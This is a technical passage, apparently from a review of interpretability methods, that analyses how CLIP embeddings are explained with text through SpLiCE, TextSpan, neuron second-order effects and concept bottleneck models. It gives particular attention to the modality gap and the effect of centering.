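Bhalla and colleagues compared cosine similarities for pairs of COCO images, pairs of captions, and image-caption pairs. Before centering, similarities within each modality clustered around a clearly positive value, while those across modalities were closer to zero. After centering, all three sets were spread around zero. This confirms that centering removed the means, but it would also happen if the photographs had nothing to do with the captions, because embeddings always average to zero once their mean is subtracted.

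Their ablation study is more informative. They removed one design choice at a time and measured three things:

- zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100
- the cosine between original and reconstructed embeddings on CIFAR-100
- the semantic relevance of the words on COCO.

Semantic relevance was measured as the Hausdorff distance between the text embeddings of the words in an explanation and those of the words in the human captions. This is the largest distance from any word in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Because both sets consist of words, the comparison does not cross the modality gap.

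Without modality alignment, SpLiCE did worse on all three. The result for semantic relevance matters most for explanations because it shows that centering improves the choice of words as well as their weights. However, the Hausdorff distance depends on the single worst word, so one stray term can dominate it. Bhalla and colleagues also removed alignment as a whole, so the result does not show how much the image mean and the text mean each contribute.

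The other ablations are consistent with the two-dimensional example. Allowing negative weights slightly improved the reconstruction but made the words less relevant, because words with negative weights often named things that were not in the image. Replacing the vocabulary with concepts written by a language model considerably lowered both accuracy and reconstruction quality.

### The words in the image mean

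To check whether subtracting the image mean also removes content, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the mean itself. Uncentered words gave "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", while centered words gave "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words relate to photographs in general, and the researchers conclude that centering removes information about the modality but no content that distinguishes one image from another.

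The check shows that no ordinary object dominates the mean. If "dog" or "kitchen" had ranked first, centering with COCO would clearly be unsafe. But the decomposition can only find content that has a text direction in the vocabulary and passes the threshold, so it would miss common visual content without a matching word. The image mean also lies on the image side of the gap, where text directions are least reliable, and the list of words does not show how much of the mean they account for.

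The list also shows which words, such as "flickr" and "posed", an uncentered comparison would favour in every photograph. This is because a word's concept bias is, apart from the rescaling, the dot product of the image mean with the centered word.

Centering keeps different embeddings distinct. The mean lies inside the sphere of embeddings, and a ray from a point inside a sphere meets the surface exactly once, so two different embeddings still point in different directions after we subtract the mean and rescale. But centering changes the meaning of the weights, which now describe how a photograph differs from the average photograph. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of reference set. If most of the reference images contained people, a photograph of a person would get less weight on "person".

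### Good classification from a poor reconstruction

To find out how much a handful of words retains, Bhalla and colleagues classified images from the reconstructed embeddings alone. All the figures are zero-shot accuracies with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32:

| Dataset | Concepts per image | Original embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
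| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

ImageNet was harder to classify with few concepts because many of its classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably, but the vocabulary then included the labels to be predicted.

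The reconstructed embeddings were much less similar to the originals than these accuracies suggest. Reconstructions from the vocabulary often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. A dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues learned from COCO images gave the highest similarity.

Random directions are a surprisingly strong baseline, because a large dictionary can partly rebuild a centered embedding by chance, even when its atoms mean nothing. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the 20 closest to any given vector have an average cosine of about 0.14 with it, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.55 with it.

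### The part of the cosine that needs no words

The restored mean raises the reconstruction cosine further. Suppose that SpLiCE finds no words for an image. The reconstruction is then the image mean, rescaled to length 1, and its average cosine with the original embeddings is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\cdot\frac{\mu_I}{\|\mu_I\|}=\|\mu_I\|.$$

If the average cosine between images is 0.3, the mean image embedding has a length of about $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, and an explanation with no words gets a cosine of about 0.55. With CLIP's average of 0.47, that cosine would be about 0.69.

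Bhalla and colleagues published cosines between the original embeddings and SpLiCE's reconstructions. They define a reconstruction with the image mean added back, so the published values include the floor. The floor will differ somewhat for datasets other than COCO, because the mean still comes from COCO.

We can work out how much of a given cosine the words contribute. Let $r$ be the cosine between the centered image and the sum of its words. If the remainders are orthogonal to the mean and we scale the sum in the best possible way before adding the mean, the final cosine is

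$$\sqrt{\|\mu_I\|^2+(1-\|\mu_I\|^2)\,r^2}.$$

For an average cosine of 0.3 between images, this gives:

| Centered cosine $r$ | Cosine after restoring the mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 |

A final cosine of 0.60 therefore looks good even when the words only loosely match the distinctive part of the image. The 20 random directions, which have a centered cosine of 0.55, would reach a final cosine of about 0.71.

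The scaling also matters, and Bhalla and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their formula, they add the mean to the sum $Cw$ without rescaling it. The penalty makes that sum short, so when the words fit badly, the mean dominates and the cosine stays near the floor. In their text, they rescale the sum to length 1 before adding the mean. Words with a centered cosine of 0.3 would then lower the final cosine to about 0.48, below what the mean achieves alone. Comparing centered vectors would avoid both complications.

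### Non-semantic content or remaining misalignment

SpLiCE's few words classify images well but reconstruct their embeddings badly, with a low cosine similarity to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP also encodes non-semantic features of the image, contrary to the second condition, while SpLiCE represents only the semantic part.

Remaining misalignment could also produce high zero-shot accuracy with a low cosine similarity. Suppose the image direction for "dog" is the text direction plus a part that no text direction has. A reconstruction from words omits that part, which lowers its cosine similarity to the original embedding. Zero-shot accuracy doesn't drop, because the classifier also consists of text directions and never used the missing part. The combination of high accuracy and low cosine similarity is therefore not evidence for one explanation over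 the other.

A classifier that learns its directions from images is a better test, since it can use content that text directions miss. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on original CLIP embeddings and applied them to the reconstructions. On CIFAR-100, the classifier scored 0.96 on reconstructions with three concepts per image and 0.97 on the original embeddings. This favours their explanation, because the words seem to retain nearly everything such a classifier needs. On MIT States, however, every version scored between 0.882 and 0.884, from four concepts up to the full embedding, so this test may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss.

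Other results favour misalignment. Badly chosen class names, lighting and camera angle are unlikely to fully explain the advantage that Radford and colleagues found for classifiers learned from images. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measured the separation for reconstructed ImageNet embeddings before and after centering. For CLIP, centering reduced the difference between the means from 0.859 to 0.339. A second measure of the mismatch barely changed, going from 0.684 to 0.686 for CLIP and from 0.666 to 0.651 for OpenCLIP.

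In the learned dictionaries, atoms from images were better at reconstructing image embeddings than atoms from captions. The part that text misses therefore contains recurring directions, since no small dictionary could capture pure noise. These directions might represent lighting and viewpoint, or the visual form of concepts that also have names, so the result fits both explanations.

Part of the error also comes from using so few concepts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which compared SpLiCE with a new decomposition, found that the cosine rose with the number of concepts. With the same number of concepts, the cosine was consistently lower for a CLIP model with 768 dimensions than for one with 512. Non-semantic content and misalignment probably both contribute to the error, but these experiments do not measure how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the two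 by building a second dictionary for the same concepts from photographs with and without each concept. If this dictionary reconstructed the embeddings of new images much better than the word dictionary does, misalignment would be the main problem.

### Whether the weights follow the content

If SpLiCE's weights track what is in a picture, removing a word should remove the corresponding information. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and measured how well two zero-shot classifiers could still recognise glasses and gender:

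| Embedding | Accuracy for glasses | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| SpLiCE without the two words | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The removal was fairly specific, since gender hardly changed. But the score for glasses, 0.69, is still well above the 0.50 of random guessing. The image mean is the same for every portrait, so the remaining information about glasses must come from the weights of other words. A zero weight for "glasses" therefore doesn't mean that the reconstruction contains no information about them. Both the reconstruction and the zero-shot classifier consist of text directions, so the test can't show whether the original image embedding stores glasses along the same direction.

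Removing the two concepts from a linear classifier built on the weights had a similar effect. Its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender. In the waterbird data, Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases with "forest" from such a classifier. Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for waterbirds on land and fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for landbirds on land. These words therefore carried information about the background that had misled the classifier.

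Two further checks compared the words with the images themselves. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and manual inspection found that at least 70 of the class's 600 images show women in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the yearly weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars. Both checks compare one word across many images, where the concept bias is constant, so they give less support to comparing the weights of different words within one image.

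Those relative weights also depend on the decomposition method. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) compared SpLiCE with its own method, GRACE, on example videos. SpLiCE put most of the weight on the first few concepts, so removing the top one sharply lowered the similarity between two related videos. GRACE spread the weight more evenly, so removing its top concept had less effect, though an even spread is not in itself more accurate.

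In a user study by Bhalla and colleagues, people preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of methods based on concept bottleneck models. This is evidence that the lists are readable and seem relevant, but people who judge an explanation by how well it fits a picture cannot tell whether the embedding contains the named concepts in those proportions.

### When "dog" disappears at the edge of the picture

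Missing words can have causes unrelated to the gap. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, applied SpLiCE to two photographs of a table and a dog. In one the dog was in the centre, and in the other it was near the edge. They then drew a red circle around the dog in the second photograph and decomposed it again. These are the weights of three concepts, where a dash means that the word was not among the eight listed:

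| Concept | Dog in the centre | Dog at the edge | Dog at the edge, circled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0.1209 | 0.1450 | 0.1562 |
| "dog" | 0.0335 | – | 0.0053 |
| "puppy" | 0.0182 | – | – |

Adding the circle also put "pets" on the list, with a weight of 0.0261. Chew and colleagues conclude that the concept of the dog vanishes from the embedding when the dog is off-centre. But the lists contain only the eight highest weights, and the lowest one listed for the uncircled photograph with the dog at the edge is 0.0072, so "dog" may have had a smaller weight rather than zero.

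The gap does not explain the difference between the photographs, because only the image embedding changes from one to another. The vocabulary, both means and the concept bias of "dog" stay the same.

A larger test without SpLiCE shows a similar effect. Chew and colleagues used 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and had each model choose among four descriptions, only one of which named both things. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, the model for which Bhalla and colleagues report their main results, chose correctly for 65.7% of the photographs with a central object and 10.5% of the others. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 62.9% and 31.9%. The difference was much smaller in a controlled version that kept the object's size fixed and changed only its position. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 17.2% for small objects in the centre and 15.1% for those near the edge, so other features of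 the photographs probably explain part of the larger difference.

Chew and colleagues trace the problem to the last layer of the image encoder. Many CLIP models take the image embedding from a single position, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. In the examples they examined, the class token attended mostly to the centre of the picture, while other positions still attended to objects near the edge. When they stopped the class token from attending to itself and redistributed that attention to the patches, accuracy for off-centre objects rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points across four models. This changes only the image encoder, so the text directions stay the same.

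The gap could still have made the disappearance more abrupt. Chew and colleagues give a formula for SpLiCE that has no centering step. If they used raw embeddings, the weight of "dog" may already have been too low in the first photograph, and a small further drop would have been enough to push it below the threshold. Decomposing both photographs with and without centering would show whether this happened.

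## Describing attention heads with text

SpLiCE explains a finished image embedding, but we can also split the embedding into contributions from different parts of the image encoder and describe each part with text. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) does this for CLIP models that use a Vision Transformer. Its algorithm, TextSpan, looks for the descriptions along which a part's output varies most from image to image. Because TextSpan uses variation instead of raw scores, it avoids the concept bias. It still compares image vectors with text vectors, so the gap can affect it in other ways.

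### An embedding as a sum of contributions

A Vision Transformer works by addition. It starts with one vector for each image patch and one for the class token, and every layer adds its output to these vectors. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately. A linear map $P$ turns the final class token into the image embedding. Before rescaling to length 1, the embedding is therefore

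$$x=P z_0+\sum_l P a_l+\sum_l P m_l,$$

where $z_0$ is the initial class token, which is the same for every image, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$ add to it.

The attention part consists of several heads. A head gives each position $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i$ and applies its own linear map $W$ to the vector at that position, so we can split its output further:

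$$P a_l=\sum_h\sum_i o_{i,l,h},\qquad o_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}.$$

Summing over positions gives the contribution of one head, and summing over layers and heads gives that of one patch. Both are vectors in the same space as the image embedding, so we can take their dot products with text directions. The split covers only direct contributions, so if a head in layer 10 changes what layer 20 computes, that effect counts towards layer 20.

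To find out which parts of the model matter, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt replaced their contributions with averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy. Replacing all MLP contributions lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%. The loss was 1.7 percentage points for the larger ViT-H/14 and 3.2 for the smaller ViT-B/16. Replacing the contributions of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. TextSpan describes the heads in those four layers, of which ViT-L/14 has 64.

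Before rescaling, the average image embedding is the sum of each part's average contribution. Anything that all images share, including their position on one side of the modality gap, is therefore spread across these averages.

### How TextSpan chooses descriptions

The candidates are 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For one head, TextSpan works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions $o_1,\dots,o_K$ for $K$ images.
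2. Project the text direction of every description onto the span of these contributions, which is the set of all their weighted sums. This discards the part of each text vector that the head cannot produce.
3. Compute the dot product of every projected text with every contribution, and choose the description whose dot products have the highest variance across the images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the texts.
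5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates TextSpan to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that approximates many vectors at once with a few shared dictionary entries.

Step 4 keeps near-synonyms from filling the list, but it also changes what the later labels refer to. After TextSpan chooses "An image with dogs", it removes the component along that direction from the vector for "An image with cats". The label still reads "An image with cats", but the vector is no longer the embedding of that phrase.

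### Why a constant offset cancels

Suppose that all contributions of a head contain the same offset $b$, so that $o_k=b+o'_k$. For any text $t$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(t\cdot o_k)=\mathrm{Var}(t\cdot b+t\cdot o'_k)=\mathrm{Var}(t\cdot o'_k),$$

because $t\cdot b$ is the same for every image. In a raw score, $t\cdot b$ would be this head's share of the concept bias. The variance removes it however large it is.

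TextSpan's objective is to maximise the variance explained by the chosen texts, and the formula for this variance subtracts the average contribution. The algorithm itself does not center the contributions and relies on the variance in step 3. An offset can then matter only indirectly, if it adds a dimension to the span in step 2 and so changes the direction that step 4 removes.

Many CLIP models also normalise the class token just before applying $P$, which adds an offset to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues divide this offset equally among the contributions. The constant part of the offset cancels, and each head in ViT-L/14 receives only 1/384 of the part that varies from image to image.

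TextSpan does not center the texts, but Gandelsman and colleagues do so elsewhere in the same paper, when they draw heatmaps of how much each patch contributes to a description's score. From each heatmap, they subtract the average heatmap over all of ImageNet's class descriptions. Since dot products are linear, this is the same as subtracting the average text embedding from the description's embedding. The thresholded heatmaps correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested in the paper.

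### What the variance leaves uncorrected

Without centering, the text mean affects the choice of description. If we write $t=\mu_T+t'$, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(t\cdot o)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T\cdot o)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_T\cdot o,\;t'\cdot o)+\mathrm{Var}(t'\cdot o).$$

The variance along $\mu_T$ is the same for every description, but the covariance differs. It favours descriptions for which the head's output along their distinctive part rises and falls with its output along the text mean. When we rank concepts for a single image by raw score, the dot product with the text mean is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect the ranking. TextSpan removes the bias from the image mean but introduces this covariance term. The effect should be weaker after the first round, because removing one description also removes part of the text mean that all descriptions share. Running TextSpan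 with centered descriptions would show how many labels change.

The projection in step 2 causes a separate problem. If $r$ is the projected text and $s^2$ is the variance of the head's contributions along $r$, the score in step 3 is $\|r\|^2s^2$. A description is therefore selected partly because much of its vector lies inside the span. Each head in ViT-L/14 computes only 64 numbers per position before mapping them to the full width, so its contributions span about 64 of the 768 dimensions. After projection, a vector in a random direction would keep about $\sqrt{64/768}$, or 0.29, of its length.

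For example, suppose a head's output has a standard deviation of 2 along a colour direction and 1 along a texture direction. If the projection of "red" lies along the colour direction with length 0.2, its score is $0.2^2\times2^2=0.16$. If the projection of "striped" lies along the texture direction with length 0.5, its score is $0.5^2\times1^2=0.25$. TextSpan picks "striped" first, although the head's output varies twice as much along the colour direction. Rescaling the projected texts to equal length would fix this, but TextSpan could then pick a description that lies almost entirely outside the span, because rescaling would enlarge the small part that lies inside it.

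Variance also ignores sign, so a description gets the same score whether the head's output moves towards it or away from it. The label therefore identifies an axis but doesn't show which end a given photograph is on.

Finally, step 3 of TextSpan always selects a description, even when none fits, whereas SpLiCE can return an empty list if no word passes its threshold. The top five descriptions for head 5 in layer 20 include "an image of samoa", "A photo with the letter K" and "Serendipitous discovery". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons for such lists: the head may have no coherent role, the candidates may lack the right description, or the head may have a clear role only in combination with others. The modality gap is a fourth possible reason. The right description may be among the candidates, but its text direction may not match the direction along which the property varies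 among images.

### Accuracy with 60 descriptions per head

To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues chose 60 descriptions for each of the 64 heads and replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto their span. They replaced the rest of the embedding with averages. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

This shows that the 60 directions together contain nearly everything in the heads' output that matters for classifying ImageNet. It does not confirm any single label, because a projection depends only on the span of the directions. Any 60 phrases with the same span would give the same accuracy, regardless of their meaning.

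Even the result about the span is less surprising than it looks. If a head's contributions fill about 64 dimensions, 60 independent directions inside that space cover all but about four of them. Almost any 60 such vectors would then do well, whether or not words could describe them.

In a more informative comparison, Gandelsman and colleagues also ran TextSpan on the 3,498 most common English words and on the same number of random vectors. ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than either at every list length from 10 to 60, so their directions match the important variation better than chance. A larger set of 28,767 descriptions, written for ImageNet's classes, gave higher accuracy than the general set when lists were short. With 60 descriptions per head, the two sets did about equally well, as we would expect if 60 directions nearly span the space.

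### Heads for colours, shapes and numbers

For some heads, the top descriptions all concern one property. These are three of the top five for each of three heads in ViT-L/14:

| Head | Apparent role | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
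| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |

A coherent list is better evidence than a single label, because five shapes would rarely appear in a row by chance. However, after seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the kinds they had found, such as colours and letters. This biased the set of candidates and made a full list of colours more likely. The counting list also mixes numbers of objects with what may be written numerals, so the label "counting" is partly an interpretation.

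Comparing images with images supports these descriptions without relying on text directions. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the photographs whose contributions from one head had the highest dot product with those of a given photograph. In their examples, searching with the colour head returned other black-and-white objects, and searching with the counting head returned other pictures with two objects. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) also finds that the specialisation of heads appears in the principal components of their outputs, which come from images alone. The top five descriptions of one head in layer 22 all refer to letters, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other researchers also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

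### Removing the background from bird photographs

If a head's label is right, removing the head should remove the property it names. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on the waterbird data, where CLIP tends to confuse the bird with its background. They read the descriptions of every head, marked those that seemed to represent locations, and replaced their contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same with 10 random heads and kept the best of five trials. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background came out worst:

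| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| 10 random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, removing random heads raised accuracy by 10 points, so the labels account for perhaps 15 of the 25 points gained. The intervention was also quite specific in this model, raising accuracy for landbirds on water from 47.7% to 72.9% while lowering it for waterbirds on water by only one point. It was less so in ViT-H/14, where accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

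This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the labels describe what the heads do. Replacing a contribution with its average leaves the image mean unchanged before rescaling, so the improvement doesn't come from a shift in the concept bias. But the test supports a broad category, "location", which people assigned after reading whole lists. The result would have been the same if "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" had been the wrong name for its direction in a head that represents places. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), which uses TextSpan as a baseline, points out that the manual work grows with the number of heads.

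### Scoring the labels

Two later studies tried to measure how clear the roles of heads are. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models. They then showed ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and asked it to name the property common to each head's five descriptions. Their entanglement score measures how often, on average, heads have the same label, so 0 would mean that every head has its own. Their association score is the proportion of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions were judged by hand to fit the label.

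Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the human judge with three language models and counted a description only if all three agreed that it fitted. From their published figures we can work out the share of heads with at least three fitting descriptions, and compare it with the association score for the same models:

| Model | Training data | Entanglement (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025) | All 5 fit (2025) |
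|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The larger models have the lowest entanglement scores, so the 2024 study concludes that they are easier to interpret. Its text also describes OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than the smaller ones, but its figures show the opposite.

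The two studies report very different shares of heads with a consistent role. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, one reports 16.6% and the other 77.1%. Broad labels may explain part of this difference. Some of the heads for which all five descriptions fit are labelled "Descriptions", "Subjects" or "Visual", which suit almost any phrase about a picture. In a check on 100 descriptions from three models, the language models' judgments agreed well with one researcher's. But all these scores come from comparing text with text, so a head could score perfectly with five consistent descriptions that do not match its effect on images.

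The 2025 study also tested the labels on images by switching heads off. When OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had to assign photographs to one of 211 countries, switching off its location heads lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%. Switching off heads with unrelated labels had little effect, which supports the labels as broad categories. However, Madasu and colleagues set the heads' attention weights to zero instead of substituting an average contribution. This also removes the heads' constant offsets and so changes the concept bias, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

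The study's more general claim, that heads with consistent descriptions matter most for accuracy, has exceptions. In ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, removing these heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.82% to 78.91%, but removing those with at most one fitting description lowered it further, to 75.38%.

### From heads to single neurons

MLP layers consist of thousands of neurons. Their direct contributions to the embedding are nearly constant, so measuring how these contributions vary tells us little. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow each neuron's output through the later attention heads to the embedding. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, this second-order effect is large for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction approximates it well:

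$$\phi_n(I)\approx s_n(I)\,r_n+b_n.$$

Here $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect, $r_n$ is the main direction in which the effect varies, and $s_n(I)$ is its strength for image $I$. Keeping $b_n$ separate removes the constant offset on the image side, as using variance does in TextSpan.

The next step writes $r_n$ as a sum of a few text directions with positive or negative weights. The texts are again uncentered, and this may affect the signs. If the weights are $\gamma_j$, then

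$$\sum_j\gamma_j t_j=\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\Big)\mu_T+\sum_j\gamma_j t'_j.$$

When $r_n$ contains little of the text mean, the weights must nearly cancel, so some must be negative. One neuron has positive weights for falling snowflakes and extreme weather and a negative weight for a bucket on a construction site. The negative weight may mean that such buckets have the opposite effect, or it may only help to cancel the text mean.

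When reconstructions from 128 descriptions per neuron replaced the neurons' effects in layer 9, ImageNet accuracy stayed close to the original model's. As with heads, this result is evidence about the directions as a whole. In this layer, $r_n$ accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the neurons' effects, but replacing the full effects with $r_n$ alone barely lowers accuracy. Classification is evidently not very sensitive to what such approximations leave out.

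A better test of the labels is to use them to fool the model. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One has both "yacht" and "cabriolet" among its top words. Gandelsman and colleagues collected words from the neurons that most affected a choice between two classes, then had an image generator draw one class alongside the objects those words name. Out of 100 pictures of dogs, the model classified an average of 22.7 as deer. Words chosen because their text embeddings were closest to the difference between the two class names fooled the model only 3.3 times. In four other tasks, the neurons' words succeeded 5.3 to 8.0 times and the closest words 0 to 5.0 times. The neurons' labels therefore predict some effects on real embeddings better than text directions alone, though most of the pictures failed to fool the model.

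### Models without a text encoder

Many vision models have no text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) splits the embeddings of five such models into parts and learns a linear map for each part, so that the mapped parts add up to approximately CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps the maps close to rotations, which preserves the relative importance of directions within a part. The mapped parts end up on the image side of CLIP's gap, so labeling them with text still requires comparing embeddings across the gap, and the labels also depend on the quality of the maps.

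Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several parts of a model often represent the same property, and one part may represent several. They therefore score each part for each property, such as colour or location. The score is the correlation, across images, between the part's contribution and the whole embedding after both are projected onto the span of the text embeddings for that property. Like a variance, a correlation ignores constant offsets. Replacing the contributions of the 10 parts most specific to location with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of bird photographs for all five models. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, which learned from images without labels, and from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP.

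Balasubramanian and colleagues' most direct test of individual labels used DeiT, a model trained to classify ImageNet. DeiT's classifier has a vector for each of the thousand classes, learned from labelled images. The researchers ran TextSpan on DeiT's parts with these vectors to get a reference list of 10 classes for each part. Then they mapped the parts into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. On average, only 18.5% of the classes matched exactly. With one shared map for all parts, the figure was 8%.

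Two random lists of 10 labels out of 1,000 would share about 1% of their labels, so the text labels carry information, but most of them differ from the labels that the model's own class vectors give. For one part, the reference list contained furniture and rooms. The list from CLIP's texts shared "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen" with it, but also included "red wolf" and "snorkel". The test doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because exact matching gives no credit for a related label, such as "bookstore" in place of "library", and errors in the maps lower the overlap further. Researchers could avoid the maps by repeating the test within CLIP, running TextSpan on the same heads once with class directions learned from images and once with the text embeddings of the class names.

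## Concept bottleneck models built from image-text scores

TextSpan describes parts of an existing model, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses concept scores to make its predictions. Early concept bottleneck models needed training images hand-labeled for every concept. With CLIP, the score for a concept such as "short muzzle" can instead come from comparing the image embedding with the concept's text embedding. Because every such score compares an image with a text, it contains the concept bias, and an explanation can change depending on whether the method subtracts that bias.

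### How text supplies the concept layer

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained image model into a concept bottleneck model without retraining it. Each concept has a vector $c_j$, and its score for an image embedding $x$ is $x\cdot c_j/\|c_j\|^2$. One way to get the vector is to collect 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, fit a linear classifier to them, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. For CLIP, the vector can instead be the text embedding of the concept's name. A separate linear classifier then predicts the class from the raw scores.

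Using text embeddings as concept vectors gave 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.7% and 52.0% for vectors learned from labelled images. The text version also had more concepts (206 and 527, against 170), so this comparison doesn't show that text gives better directions. The original CLIP model with an ordinary linear classifier reached 88.8% and 70.1%.

In Label-free CBM, text plays a less direct part. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask the language model GPT-3 for the typical features of each class and compute CLIP scores between these phrases and all training images. The scores serve only as training targets. A linear map from the features of any image model, which need not be CLIP, learns to produce one number per concept that rises and falls with the CLIP scores. If $P_j$ lists the CLIP scores of concept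 $j$ over the training images and $q_j$ lists the new numbers, training maximises

$$\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar P_j^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_j^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar P_j^{\,3}\|}.$$

The bar means that each list is standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing each entry gives more weight to the images with the strongest scores. Adding a constant to every entry of $P_j$ shifts its mean by the same constant, so $\bar P_j$ stays the same and the concept bias has no effect. Oikarinen and colleagues also standardise the learned concept scores before training the final classifier.

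*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, which also gets its concepts from GPT-3 but uses CLIP's raw dot products as scores. LaBo selects the same number of concepts for each class, favouring those that distinguish the class from others and cover varied features. The classifier's weights come from a softmax, which makes them all positive.

| Method | Role of the text | Scores that the classifier uses | Constant offset per concept |
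|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | text embeddings are the concept vectors | raw | remains in the scores |
| Label-free CBM | image-text scores are training targets for a projection | standardised over the training images | removed |
| LaBo | text embeddings are the concept vectors | raw | remains in the scores |

Standardising removes only part of the gap's effect in Label-free CBM. It removes the constant term and the concept bias from the four-term expansion of a concept score, because both are the same for every image. The term $x'\cdot\mu_T$ varies from image to image, so the projection learns to reproduce it along with $x'\cdot t'$.

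Label-free CBM also uses raw scores once, to discard concepts that seem to be missing from the training images. It averages each concept's five highest CLIP scores and drops the concept if the average is below a cut-off. A concept with a low bias can fail this test even though it is present. The effect seems small, however. Removing the filter increased the number of concepts from 142 to 147 in the CIFAR-10 model and from 4,380 to 4,478 in the ImageNet model, and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

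### One prediction, two explanations

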